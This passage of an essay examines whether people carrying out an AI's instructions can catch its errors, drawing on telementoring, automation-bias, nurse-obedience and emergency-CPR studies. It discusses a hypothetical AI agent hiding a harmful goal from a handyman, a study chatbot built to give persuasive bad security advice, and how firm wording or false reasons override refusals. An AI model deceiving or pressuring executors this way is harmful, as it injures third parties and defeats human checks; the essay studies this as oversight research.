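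The models in this trial also gave less direction than a telementor, who watches the work and speaks up unprompted. Participants decided when to ask and what to ask about, and a novice who doesn't know that a step has gone wrong has no reason to ask about it.

### Where the competence lies

When a novice completes a skilled procedure under direction, most of the credit belongs to the director. In the hernia trial, the same three residents gave the local anaesthetic in every group. They got it right in 4 of 15 operations beside a silent surgeon and in 14 of 15 with a remote mentor. Even allowing for generous scoring, the guidance was what changed between the groups. In 14 of the 15 telementored operations, the residents reported that the mentor had changed their surgical strategy at some step.

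*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* describes a trial in which novices scanned the hearts of 240 patients with a program called HeartFocus. The program automatically recorded pictures it rated as good enough, and 99.7% of these clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% of the clips the novices recorded manually. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people presumably recorded by hand mostly when the program had failed to find a good view. But the program was evidently very reliable at recognising a good picture, and the novices could benefit from this without being able to do it themselves.

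The laboratory trial is a contrasting case that fits the same pattern. Its participants had eight weeks in which they could check the models' advice against anything on the internet. If they had been able to judge that advice, its errors should have mattered less.

The Australian results and the trial in which only experienced doctors benefited suggest that the executor needs some skill before direction helps, and that how much depends on the job. The executor may also learn. Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, lent ultrasound devices to 38 hospital residents for two weeks, half of them with AI guidance, then tested the residents on a different make of device. Those who had used the guidance took about two and a half minutes to capture a set of five heart views, compared with four and a half for the others,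 and their pictures were better. They had used their devices only about five times. A shop assistant who works for the same AI every day might learn enough to question it, but somebody hired for a single errand won't have the chance.

None of this measures oversight. Of the two rates for judging an executor, the telementoring trials measure almost only the false-alarm rate, because the surgeons' instructions were presumably nearly all correct. The novices did what the surgeons told them, so their false-alarm rate was close to zero. A perfect judge of instructions would have the same rate, and so would a person who follows every instruction. To distinguish the two, researchers need to observe what the executor does when the director is wrong.

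### When an AI replaces the surgeon

An AI could give the corpsman on the *Mercy* the same instructions as the surgeon in San Diego did, but the corpsman would have less reason to follow them without question.

The surgeon and the corpsman both want the patient to live, and each knows that the other does, so the corpsman can reasonably trust the surgeon's instructions without being able to check each step. In the hernia trial, the remote mentor had also supervised each resident in at least five earlier operations. A person carrying out an AI agent's instructions may not know or share the goal that its user and training have given it. The agent trying to empty Flat A by March gave correct instructions and the handyman followed them correctly, so the job would count as a complete success by the standards of a telementoring trial. These trials therefore provide evidence about execution errors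 and instruction errors, but almost none about hidden harmful purposes.

An AI may also be unable to see what it is directing. Expert surgeons guided corpsmen less successfully when they had only a voice link, and an AI that works through text messages has even less to go on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from preparations for a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A version of ChatGPT that could use audio and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to a text-based reasoning model, which is now old.

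This difference between AI and human directors may not last. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that uses smart glasses to follow a person through a long procedure and offer help at the right step. *EgoVoice* (2026) trained a model on recordings of human instructors guiding people through tasks, so that it would learn from first-person video when to speak and what to say. Such a director should catch more of the executor's mistakes, but it will not make the executor any better at noticing the director's mistakes.

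A surgeon who directs an operation badly can lose their licence, but an AI can't be deterred in this way. The law on human mentors is not fully settled either. Rojas-Muñoz and colleagues write that nobody has yet determined who is responsible if a telementoring system malfunctions or a patient receives negligent care. According to Yadav and colleagues, health systems also differ on licensing and liability when a remote surgeon temporarily takes control of the instruments. When an AI directs the work, any deterrent has to act on the company that built the system or the person who deployed it. The company can respond more thoroughly than a medical board, because it can withdraw or correct every copy of a model at once, but it has to find out about the problem first.

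Finally, a surgeon can guide only one operation at a time, while an AI can direct thousands of people at once. That is much of its appeal in places like rural Australia. But a model that is wrong about a step may give the same wrong instruction to everyone who reaches it, whereas different surgeons tend to misremember different things. In the laboratory trial, 77 people relied on the same few models.

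People who rarely notice bad instructions could also provide more useful oversight in large numbers. Suppose an AI gives the same bad instruction to 100 people, each with an independent 8% chance of noticing the problem and refusing. About eight will refuse, which would be a strong warning if people rarely refuse good instructions. But someone has to collect and compare the refusals, preferably before the others follow the instruction.

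## Whether a novice notices a mistake

The chance that someone stops a bad instruction must vary a great deal from job to job, and it depends largely on whether they notice the mistake. To notice it, they have to compare what they see with some idea of how it should be. The café staff in Stockholm had such an idea about eggs. Someone who has never looked inside an electrical cabinet doesn't know how the cables should look, so he can't tell a wrong step from a right one and his d′ is 0.

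*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it helps to keep the correct result in view. In the study, 56 psychology students searched a room for a target among 48 objects, all built from coloured toy blocks. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which overlays graphics on the wearer's view. In some trials the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, and in others it kept the picture on display instead.

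For half of the students, one cue in six was wrong. The target was missing from the room, and the arrow pointed to a lookalike in its place. Some of the lookalike's parts differed from the target's in colour and shape. The researchers had warned these students that the cues might be unreliable and told them to select a plain blue block if they couldn't see the target.

The students gave the right answer 89% of the time when the arrow was correct and 13% of the time when it was wrong. They had only a five-second memory of the target to check the object against, and most of those who followed the arrow evidently didn't check very closely. When the picture stayed in view, the figures were 80% and 43%, so students still missed more than half of the substitutions.

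Following the arrow was reasonable. Across right and wrong cues, these figures work out to about 76% correct answers with the arrow and 74% with the picture, and the arrow was much faster. But a habit that serves a person well on average can still make them nearly useless as a check on whatever they are following.

### Judging one's own work

Surgical teachers have long studied whether trainees can judge their own work, because trainees often have to practise without anyone to correct them. A trainee who can't tell whether their own stitch is good presumably can't tell whether an instruction about where to place it is good either, since both judgements need the same knowledge.

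*Self-Assessment of Surgical Skills* (2020) reviewed 40 studies in which 1,753 people rated their own performance and were also rated by experts. People with more experience judged themselves more accurately, as did people who watched a video of themselves afterwards. Stress made them less accurate. Those who misjudged their performance tended to overrate it.

The link between self-assessment and performance can be quite weak. In *Are residents accurate in their assessments of their own surgical skills?*, 216 surgical residents scored themselves after an examination. Their scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the objective ones, so they accounted for about 12% of the variation in the objective scores. *Structured assessment of a cadaveric orthopedic surgical training program*, a small veterinary study, compared trainees' ratings of themselves with three experts' ratings using kappa, a statistic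 that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Surgical residents had kappas of 0.31 to 0.40 with the experts, and interns, who had less training, had kappas of 0, 0 and 0.1.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Medical education during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on students who learned to examine the head and neck through an online course. Before a practical exam, they rated their own competence, and 81.9% of their ratings were within a point of the examiner's. Agreement was highest for examining the mouth and throat (94.4%) and lowest for examining the ear with an otoscope (66.7%). This may be because anyone can tell whether they have seen a mouth clearly, whereas a beginner may not be sure what an eardrum should look like.

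People can also quickly get better at judging their own performance. In *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, anaesthesia trainees led a team through the same simulated emergency four times, with a debriefing after each. They overestimated themselves in the first two rounds but not in the last two. Someone who carries out a task for an AI only once doesn't get this practice, and probably isn't debriefed.

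People who are better at spotting errors also seem to be better at avoiding them. Bann, Khan and colleagues (2005), in *Surgical skill is predicted by the ability to detect errors*, tested 38 surgeons. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, surgeons who were better at recognising errors also performed better on the other surgical tasks.

Humm, Peckham-Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical experience and identification of errors in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, asked ten surgeons to mark every error in nine videos of gallbladder removals. Two of them reported 357 errors between them, against 550 for the other eight, which suggests that surgeons differ widely in how readily they call something an error. Humm and colleagues excluded those two. Among the remaining eight, the juniors reported about as many errors as the consultants, but not always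 the same kinds. Consultants and senior trainees pointed out places where the surgeon had separated the gallbladder along the wrong layer of tissue. The juniors never did, although they had each taken part in dozens of these operations. Eight people can't settle much, but one would expect juniors to miss this kind of error, because recognizing it requires knowing where the right layer is.

Ruis, Rosser and colleagues, in *The Hands and Head of a Surgeon*, recorded what 45 surgical residents said while finishing a simulated hernia repair. The number of errors a resident made did not predict the quality of the repair, but how they responded to errors did. Weaker residents tended to make a plan only after slips of the hand, such as dropping an instrument, which are the easiest errors to identify. Stronger residents also made a plan after subtler errors, such as pulling two sutures through the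 same hole, which left the mesh unable to hold its position.

Nearly all of these people were doctors or vets, or were training to be. A shop assistant or courier would presumably notice fewer of the subtle errors but about as many of the dropped instruments. The people studied were also looking for errors in their own work or a stranger's, whereas an executor has to find fault with the person or AI instructing them.

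### A pointer in the wrong place

One study of telementoring recorded a few mistakes by the mentor that the researchers had not planned. For *How Trainees Use the Information from Telepointers in Remote Instruction*, Semsar, McGowan and colleagues (2019) filmed 12 surgical trainees at a hospital in Maryland as they practised part of a gallbladder removal on a physical model. In this type of keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small openings and watches the instruments on a screen. The trainees had to free two small tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, from the membrane over them, then clip and cut each one.

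An experienced surgeon stood on the other side of a divider, where he could see the same picture as the trainee but not the trainee. He gave spoken instructions and moved his hand in front of a motion sensor to steer a green dot, called a telepointer, around the trainee's screen. The trainees ranged from an intern and first-year residents to a surgical fellow with advanced experience.

Semsar and colleagues used conversation analysis to study the 92 minutes of video. In this method, researchers transcribe talk and gestures in fine detail, including pauses and overlaps, to see how people respond to each other from moment to moment. It is good for showing how a misunderstanding arises, but it doesn't produce error rates. Because the study had only one trainer, some of what the researchers saw may have been specific to him.

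The most important difficulty was that trainees often relied mainly on the dot and paid less attention to what the trainer was saying. In one exchange, the trainer wanted a first-year resident to slide the lower jaw of his grasper under the artery, through a gap the resident had just made. The trainer said "blood vessel", but his hand drifted as he spoke, and the dot slid down from the artery to the duct. The resident grabbed the duct. The trainer said "No" and then, after a short pause, "that's the duct." The resident stopped and pulled back. The trainer told him the red structure was the artery and pointed to it, and the resident took hold of it where the trainer was pointing.

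The resident had enough information to notice the mistake, because the voice and the dot contradicted each other and he had worked on the correct spot moments before. Semsar and colleagues suggest that he had too much to attend to and reacted to the most conspicuous thing on the screen. The trainer caught the error because he knew which tube the instrument should be holding and saw it close on the other one.

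This mistake was easy to correct because the trainer knew where the artery was and only his hand had slipped. If he had mistaken the duct for the artery, he would have pointed at the duct with confidence, watched the resident grab it and told him to carry on. An AI that misidentifies something in a video would do the same, and only the person following the dot could catch the mistake.

A third-year resident did better. The trainer told him to take the membrane from the bottom while the dot was resting on the top, and he correctly took it from the bottom. He may have weighed the two instructions, or he may not have been looking at the dot. Semsar and colleagues saw a couple of cases like this, and many more in which the resident followed the dot instead of what the trainer said. Another first-year resident followed the dot to the right place but held his instrument the wrong way round, and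 the trainer had to tell him three times to turn the tips inwards.

The dot could also show only one place at a time. The trainer told the surgical fellow to grip the membrane with one hand and separate tissue elsewhere with the other, and left the dot on the place to grip. The fellow, the most experienced of the 12, misread the instruction and began separating tissue at the dot too. Another trainee, who was given the same two steps one after the other, didn't make this mistake.

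Trainees still did not find the dot sufficient for steps with serious consequences. Before clipping or cutting, most asked the trainer to confirm the location. The fellow, for example, put the tips of his scissors on the marked spot, asked "right here?" and cut only after the trainer agreed. Trainees did not ask for confirmation before gripping or separating tissue.

This habit is encouraging, since it means people slow down at the steps where a mistake would matter most. The trainee's question prompts the trainer to look again, so it should catch a slip. But it mainly checks whether the trainee has understood the trainer. It can't do much about a trainer's mistaken belief, because the trainer will answer the question with that belief in mind.

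### A tourniquet that might be loose

The trainer could correct the resident because he saw the grasper close on the duct. *Smarter faster just-in-time hemorrhage control* (Kirkpatrick, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in which the mentor had no live video. In winter, three volunteers in Kananaskis Country, Alberta, 94 km from the nearest major hospital involved in the study, each phoned a mentor while pretending to be alone and bleeding badly. None had practical familiarity with the equipment for stopping bleeding. A drone lowered a kit within arm's reach. The phone signal was too poor for video, so the volunteers described their injuries, sent photographs and put the phone on speaker.

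The mentor talked each volunteer through tightening a tourniquet on a simulated limb, packing gauze into a simulated wound and closing another with a clamp. All three volunteers succeeded at every task, although one packed the wound with uneven pressure. The hardest part of applying the tourniquet was getting it in the right place and tight enough.

Neither the mentor nor the volunteer was well placed to notice a loose tourniquet. The mentor knew how tight it should be but couldn't feel it, and a photograph of a strap shows little about its tension. The volunteer could feel the strap but had never tightened one, so didn't know how it should feel. A study coordinator on the spot had the knowledge and could feel the strap, and verified that the tasks had succeeded, but someone really bleeding alone in the mountains would have no coordinator to check.

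On a real limb, even a novice could see that a tourniquet was too loose, because blood would still be flowing. The mentor can also give the volunteer a test, such as tightening until the bleeding stops or checking whether a finger still fits under the strap. A complete novice can use such a test to catch their own mistakes in following the instructions, but not mistakes in the instructions themselves, because both come from the same mentor. If the mentor is wrong about how tight a tourniquet should be, the volunteer will tighten it to the wrong point and think it is right.

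An independent standard would have to come from somewhere else, such as earlier training, which can fade. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a follow-up in which lay people who had taken a standard bleeding-control course performed adequately less than 4% of the time when researchers retested them.

### When the guidance is wrong on purpose

Most telementoring research counts the novice's errors and assumes the mentor is competent. *Tele-mentoring* (Oussi, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) is typical. Ten Swedish medical students practised on a keyhole-surgery simulator with feedback from an instructor 900 km away, and ten practised alone. The researchers measured scores, times and how far the instruments travelled. The instructor mostly spoke between exercises and interrupted only when an obvious mistake kept a student from finishing. Studies of AI guidance can have the same emphasis. *Towards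 Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) examined the performance, learning and experience of 12 people who followed recipes or applied a tourniquet unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent.

None of the telementoring trials described so far had the mentor give wrong instructions on purpose, although such a trial wouldn't be hard to run on a mannequin. The mentor could mark the wrong structure once or twice per session, and the researchers could count how many trainees objected before cutting.

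The closest evidence so far comes from experiments with software. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were trying out a new security chatbot. The participants knew Windows but were not security professionals. Each set up a work laptop by asking the chatbot about five topics and then changing the settings on a virtual machine. They could not check the advice online. The chatbot was meant to give good advice on the first three topics, but for the last two the researchers secretly switched to a version that they had trained to give bad advice with plausible reasons. They varied the order of the topics so that six people used the bad version for each topic.

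| Topic | Bad advice | Participants who distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Switch it off, or set the longest possible delay | 5 of 6 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 4 of 5 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 3 of 5 |
| Firewall | Open two ports (channels for incoming data) that should stay closed | 3 of 6 |
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at the same time | 2 of 6 |

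Two ratings are missing from the table. Participants distrusted the bad advice in 17 of 28 cases (61%) and the supposedly good advice in 8 of 42 (19%). If distrust counts as noticing, d′ is a little over 1, so participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. This estimate is probably too high. One participant distrusted the antivirus advice partly because of the brands it recommended, and another stopped trusting the firewall advice after trying to apply it in the wrong program. Lit and colleagues also used participants' actions to classify some of the middling ratings.

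The differences between topics are more informative than the total, even with such small numbers. Anyone can picture a stranger sitting down at an unlocked laptop, but few people know what a port does. A little knowledge of the wrong sort can also make bad advice more convincing. Two antivirus programs can interfere with each other, but the advice to add a second was persuasive because its justification, that the second might catch what the first missed, sounds like common sense. One participant called it "a smart move".

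Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice they received, and four followed some of it. Lit and colleagues report that participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks the wrong way. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the eight who followed all of the bad advice would already account for 16 tasks at two each, but by either figure participants followed the bad advice at least half of the time. Some of them did so despite having doubts, so they failed to refuse the advice rather than failing to notice a problem.

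Participants also seemed to judge the chatbot by what they could check. Its directions to Windows settings were accurate, so they tended to trust its security advice more. One person was puzzled when the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, yet trusted it more than in the previous task, apparently because it had led them to the right menu. The same thing could easily happen to the man at the cabinet. If the voice in his earpiece correctly predicts that he will see a grey panel with four screws, he may be more inclined to trust it about which cable to move, although the two are barely related.

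*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people show it when they overlook problems that a system has failed to flag and when they act on a system's wrong advice. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In physical work, checking nearly always takes extra effort. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) notes that step-by-step instructions in augmented reality can also make people less able to spot earlier mistakes.

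These studies don't show how much better experts do, because Lit and colleagues excluded security professionals and Warden and colleagues tested only students. Experts can also miss mistakes, though. Warden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which soldiers looked for hostile targets with the help of cues that were right 85% of the time. When the cue was wrong, an arrow in a headset misled the soldiers more than a handheld display did. The arrow also made them miss other dangerous targets that it hadn't pointed out. In the heart-sound study, most of the physicians and senior students didn't report that their AI was getting worse until somebody asked.

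### What a person on the spot can notice

The executor has a big advantage over the director because he is there. He can smell gas, feel that a pipe is hot or hear somebody shouting in the next room, all of which a camera misses. This gives him much better evidence of what is happening, though the director may have a better idea of what should be happening.

Inexperience can even help a person notice a problem. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of how clinicians overlook things in plain view, describes an experiment in which senior medical students and qualified anaesthesiologists watched a video of a simulated abdominal operation and reported anything abnormal. When the patient's head moved, 38 of the 46 students noticed (83%), compared with 13 of the 31 anaesthesiologists (42%). The students also spotted a leaky catheter more often, though the difference was smaller (39% against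 23%). The anaesthesiologists were probably concentrating on the heart and breathing, as their job requires, and the students knew less about what they could safely ignore.

These students had years of medical training, so they weren't novices in the way a courier would be. But people can recognise many dangers without training. Whatever their instructions, most people would stop, or at least realise something was wrong, if a cabinet started to smoke or the person they were treating turned blue.

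Correct procedures can look alarming too. Opening an airway can mean cutting into the front of the neck, and a tourniquet that is tight enough usually hurts. A novice who took blood or pain as a sign of error would stop many procedures that were going well. After the director explains that some bleeding is normal, the novice still cannot tell how much is too much. Common sense is therefore most useful in jobs where nothing alarming should happen, such as moving a parcel or closing a valve.

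A novice's oversight is most useful for execution errors, provided the novice can see or feel the result. But a person can notice that something is wrong without knowing what. The most common mistake among the students Oussi and colleagues tested was to grip a rope at the wrong angle and then try to force it through a loop. They must have felt that it wasn't going through, but they pushed harder instead of correcting the angle.

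An executor will also notice some errors in the instructions, mainly crude ones that produce a warning sign while there is still time to stop. For example, he might smell burning as he tightens a connection. He would get no such warning if the instructions told him to close the wrong one of two identical valves.

Being on site helps an executor least when the director is hiding a harmful purpose, because the harm often happens elsewhere or after the executor has left. If the tenant of Flat A came down to the basement and begged the handyman to leave her water on, he would realise that something was wrong. But a deceptive director can send him while she is at work.

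## Whether a person who has doubts stops

If the tenant came down to the basement and begged, the handyman might still apologise and close the valve. Some of the people who set up laptops with the sabotaged chatbot doubted its advice but changed settings anyway. We therefore need separate evidence on whether people who notice a problem then refuse to act. The most famous study of this took place in a psychiatric hospital in the 1960s.

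### A telephone order on the night shift

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how the psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether nurses would obey a doctor's order that could harm a patient. A member of his team phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom knew him, and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to check the medicine cabinet for Astroten, a drug whose label set the daily limit at 10 mg, and then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient called Mr Jones. He said that he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

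Astroten was not a real drug, and the pills were sugar. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses began to carry out the order, and a hidden observer stopped them before the patient received anything.

The nurses had four good reasons to refuse. They did not know the caller, hospital rules barred them from giving medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum. They did not need to know anything about Astroten to recognize these problems. Yet only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

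The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of the 21 who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

These interviews allow a rough estimate of how often people who notice a problem refuse to go ahead. Ten or eleven nurses noticed the dose and went ahead. If the one who refused had also noticed it, one in 11 or 12 of those who noticed refused, or less than 10%. The true figure could be lower, because a nurse who had just set off to give an overdose had a reason to claim not to have read the label.

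But the nurses who noticed the discrepancy in the dose assumed that the doctor knew something they didn't, rather than concluding that it was a mistake. A novice under remote guidance is in the same position for most of the procedure, because much of what the mentor asks for will look odd. Whether this counts as a failure to notice or a failure to refuse doesn't change the share of bad instructions stopped, but it does affect the remedy, because encouraging people to be braver won't help those who think the order is fine.

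The nurses also said that doctors habitually gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused, so a telephone order, one of the four warning signs, was normal for them. Simply Psychology suggests that the study may show more about how routine rule-breaking makes people less cautious than about obedience to an outrageous order.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse, including all 21 students. These were different people, with nothing at stake and nobody hurrying them, so the comparison doesn't show how far any one person's behaviour departs from their intentions. But Mazzocco and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and behaviour in 2025, when they asked 414 adults online to predict the results of Milgram's obedience experiments. The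 participants expected much less obedience than Milgram had found, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the real figure made no significant difference to their predictions about themselves. An employer who asks staff whether they would refuse a dangerous instruction from an AI should therefore expect a reassuring answer and give it little weight.

### The same order for a familiar drug

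In 1977, Rank and Jacobson reported a similar experiment in which only two of 18 nurses prepared to give an overdose. The nurses' knowledge of the drug may not explain the whole drop from 95% to 11%, because several other things also differed between the experiments.

| | Hofling (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor none of the nurses had met | Used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
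| Drug | Invented, and not on the ward's stock list | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult them freely |
| Nurses and period | 22 nurses in the mid-1960s | 18 other nurses, about a decade later |
| Began to give the overdose | 21 | 2 |

The familiar drug, the colleagues and any changes in nursing over the decade are more likely explanations for the drop than the doctor's familiar name. A nurse should be readier to obey a doctor she knows than a stranger, although a doctor she knows is also easier to ring back. Rank and Jacobson thought that nurses won't give an overdose on a doctor's word alone if they understand how the drug can harm and are free to talk to each other as usual. The study's design can't separate the effects of those two advantages, because no group of nurses had one without the other. It therefore can't support the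 claim by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, that talking to colleagues alone made the difference.

Knowing the drug and being able to consult a colleague probably also work together. A nurse who suspects that a dose of Valium is too high can ask another nurse, who will know the drug too. A colleague asked about 20 mg of Astroten could have read the label but could not have said whether the dose was dangerous.

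The man at the electrical cabinet is much more like Hofling's nurses. He doesn't know the voice in his earpiece, he has never seen the equipment, and he is alone. He is worse off than they were because he has no hospital rules or label to point to. But the nurses had to work with doctors for the rest of their careers, and he may never hear from the AI again.

Dr Smith's promise to sign the form may also have mattered, because he was offering to take responsibility away from the nurse. JoVE cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who had defied an inappropriate order felt more personally responsible than nurses who had complied. They may have defied the order because they felt responsible, or defying it may have strengthened that feeling. If feeling responsible does lead people to refuse, a director could make refusal less likely just by saying "this is on me".

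### Doubting with other people in the room

Having colleagues present doesn't always lead a person with doubts to stop. In a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues, 48 hospital teams tried to resuscitate a child, and an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug for the heart rhythm. Twenty-four teams followed the order, although each had several professionals who could have objected. Suppose, for illustration, that each team had four members, each with the same independent chance of stopping the order. For half the teams to stop it, that chance would have to be only about 16%, because 1 − 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. In practice, the members' chances were probably not independent, since people in a team look to each other to see whether anything is wrong. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

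Students did somewhat better in a 2022 simulation by Violato and colleagues, in which the problem was easier to see. An actor playing a senior anaesthesiologist repeatedly failed to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of the 59 respiratory therapy and paramedic students, 38 (64%) challenged him directly. Those with more to think about challenged him more often, although pressure might be expected to make people more obedient. But the students were objecting to what someone else was doing, while an executor who objects also has to stop their own work.

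Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s come closest to isolating the step from noticing a problem to refusing to continue. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and used four standard phrases to urge on anyone who hesitated. In the first version, the other person banged on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. Participants needed no training to realise that something was wrong. All 40 went up to 300 volts, five stopped there, and 26 (65%) continued to the maximum of 450.

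About a third of the participants refused to continue, but only after giving shocks of at least 300 volts. How much harm such a late refusal prevents depends on the job. If an AI has someone empty a warehouse of goods that belong to somebody else, a worker who stops halfway saves half of the goods. If the job is a single act, such as closing a valve or cutting a cable, it is too late to refuse once the worker has done it.

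### Refusing instructions that are right

Emergency telephone calls show the opposite failure, which is refusing a good instruction. When somebody's heart stops, the person who calls for an ambulance is usually not a medic. The dispatcher, as director, tells the caller, as executor, how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pushing hard and fast on the patient's chest to keep blood moving. The instruction is nearly always worth following, because the patient will almost certainly die without treatment. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 studies of real calls and reports that callers refuse in 23.5% to 50.3% of cases.

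"Refuse" is too strong a word for many of these cases. The lower figure comes from *Impact of dispatcher assisted CPR on ROSC rates* (Siman-Tov, Strugo and colleagues, 2021), which examined a year of cardiac arrests recorded by Israel's national ambulance service. Callers accepted the instructions in 76.5% of incidents, and the remaining 23.5% includes cases where CPR was not feasible. The upper figure appears to come from a Hong Kong study in which, according to Imbriaco and colleagues, 48% of callers declined because they were not with the patient. Those callers declined because they could not carry out the instruction, and had not judged whether it was right.

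Outright refusal seems to be considerably rarer. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* compared 211 calls from emotionally stressed people with 444 from calmer ones. Stressed callers refused outright in 10.0% of calls and calmer callers in 5.9%. Far more often, callers could not move the patient into position (33.2% of calls from stressed callers and 20.3% from calmer ones).

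*What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 recorded calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service, excluding callers who weren't with the patient. Somebody started CPR in 94% of the calls, and only one caller resisted and then hung up. But nearly every call involved some difficulty. Communication was difficult in 48% of them, for example because of a distorted line. Strong emotion interfered in 45.5%, and physical problems, such as a heavy patient, in 38.5%. In 14%, the rescuer wanted to do something other than what the dispatcher had said.

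Most of the Scottish callers' doubts delayed CPR but did not prevent it. Callers who worried about doing harm took a median of 110 seconds to begin CPR after the instruction, against 51 seconds for those who didn't mention this worry. Those who said they did not know how took 127 seconds, against 49 for those who didn't say so. Such a delay is dangerous for a patient whose chances of survival fall by about 10% a minute. If the instruction were wrong, however, the delay might give the dispatcher time to realise it.

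Some callers object to the instruction itself. In *Caller resistance to perform cardio-pulmonary resuscitation in emergency calls for cardiac arrest*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2020) studied 65 Australian calls in which the caller at first resisted performing CPR. They distinguish callers who said CPR wasn't possible ("I can't do it") from those who relied on their own knowledge or opinion ("I think it's too late"). *The psychological and behavioural factors associated with laypeople initiating CPR*, a systematic review, found that concerns that CPR would be futile came up in 50% of those 65 calls, and in 28% and 23% of the calls in two other studies. Fear of doing harm and fear of legal consequences came up in only 3% and 1% of calls in the study that counted them.

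These opinions are sometimes wrong. In about one in five cardiac arrest calls, the caller says the patient is already dead. Imbriaco and colleagues report that 38% of these callers declined CPR, compared with 10% of other callers. They also report that 15% of the patients described as dead regained a heartbeat.

An executor's refusal is most useful when it rests on something the director doesn't know, and a caller sometimes knows more than the dispatcher. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, a study of ambulance call-takers' experiences, one call-taker recalled a man who declined to drag a very ill woman in her nineties onto the floor. The call-taker thought the man wanted her to die peacefully, and sympathised with him. The man knew the patient, while the protocol for a stopped heart was the same for everybody.

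### How the instruction is worded

To be informative, a refusal should depend on what the director asks for, but in practice it also depends a great deal on how the director asks. *‘We're going to do CPR’* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) examined how dispatchers introduced CPR in 424 Australian emergency calls.

| How the dispatcher put it | Example | Callers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| As a question about willingness | "Do you want to do CPR?" | 43% |
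| As an obligation | "We need to do CPR" | 84% |
| As something about to happen | "We are going to do CPR" | 97% |

The dispatchers chose their own words, and one who heard reluctance in a caller's voice might well have asked more tentatively, so the callers' existing reluctance may explain some of this gap. But a gap of 54 percentage points is large, and it makes sense that people often say no when asked whether they want to do something frightening.

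Firmer wording is plainly better for the patient, but its effect is a bad sign about the caller's judgement, because the action was the same in each row and only the grammar changed. A dispatcher who had mistaken a faint for a cardiac arrest could say "we are going to do CPR" just as firmly. Firm wording changes how readily a person refuses any instruction (the criterion) but not how well they can tell good instructions from bad (d′).

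Persistence can also overcome a refusal. Of the 66 callers in the 2018 study who declined at first, 25 (38%) agreed after the dispatcher had made several attempts. Dispatchers in Taiwan have tried a protocol based on persuasion techniques from marketing. According to Imbriaco and colleagues, callers started compressions sooner under it, although the increase in the share who agreed was not statistically significant. If a director can persuade more than a third of reluctant executors, a refusal is often not final, and an AI can keep asking politely for as long as the person stays on the line.

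Giving a reason also helps. In the 2020 study, callers who thought CPR was pointless seemed more willing to do it after the call-taker explained its purpose, for example by saying "this is to help him in the meantime". Telling them "it's up to you" did not seem to work. The explanation was true, and a caller who understands the purpose can better judge what happens next. But the callers couldn't check it, and a false explanation would presumably have persuaded them just as well. The agent trying to empty Flat A could likewise persuade the handyman by falsely claiming that a pipe has burst.

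### Whether people obey an AI in the same way

An AI agent lacks much of what made Dr Smith persuasive. Simply Psychology cites a 1974 study by Bickman, which found that people obeyed a uniformed guard more readily than a civilian, whether or not the guard was watching them. Bickman concluded that the guard's power probably came from his legitimacy. An AI has no uniform and belongs to no profession. One of Luna's employees described his supervisor as barely there, and another bought snacks after Luna had withdrawn its approval.

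In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), participants did the tedious job of renaming computer files by hand, and an experimenter urged them to go on whenever they tried to stop. When the experimenter was a human, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when it was a small humanoid robot. The robot evidently had less authority, but nearly half of the people it instructed still obeyed it to the end. The task harmed no one, so those who stopped were presumably just tired of it.

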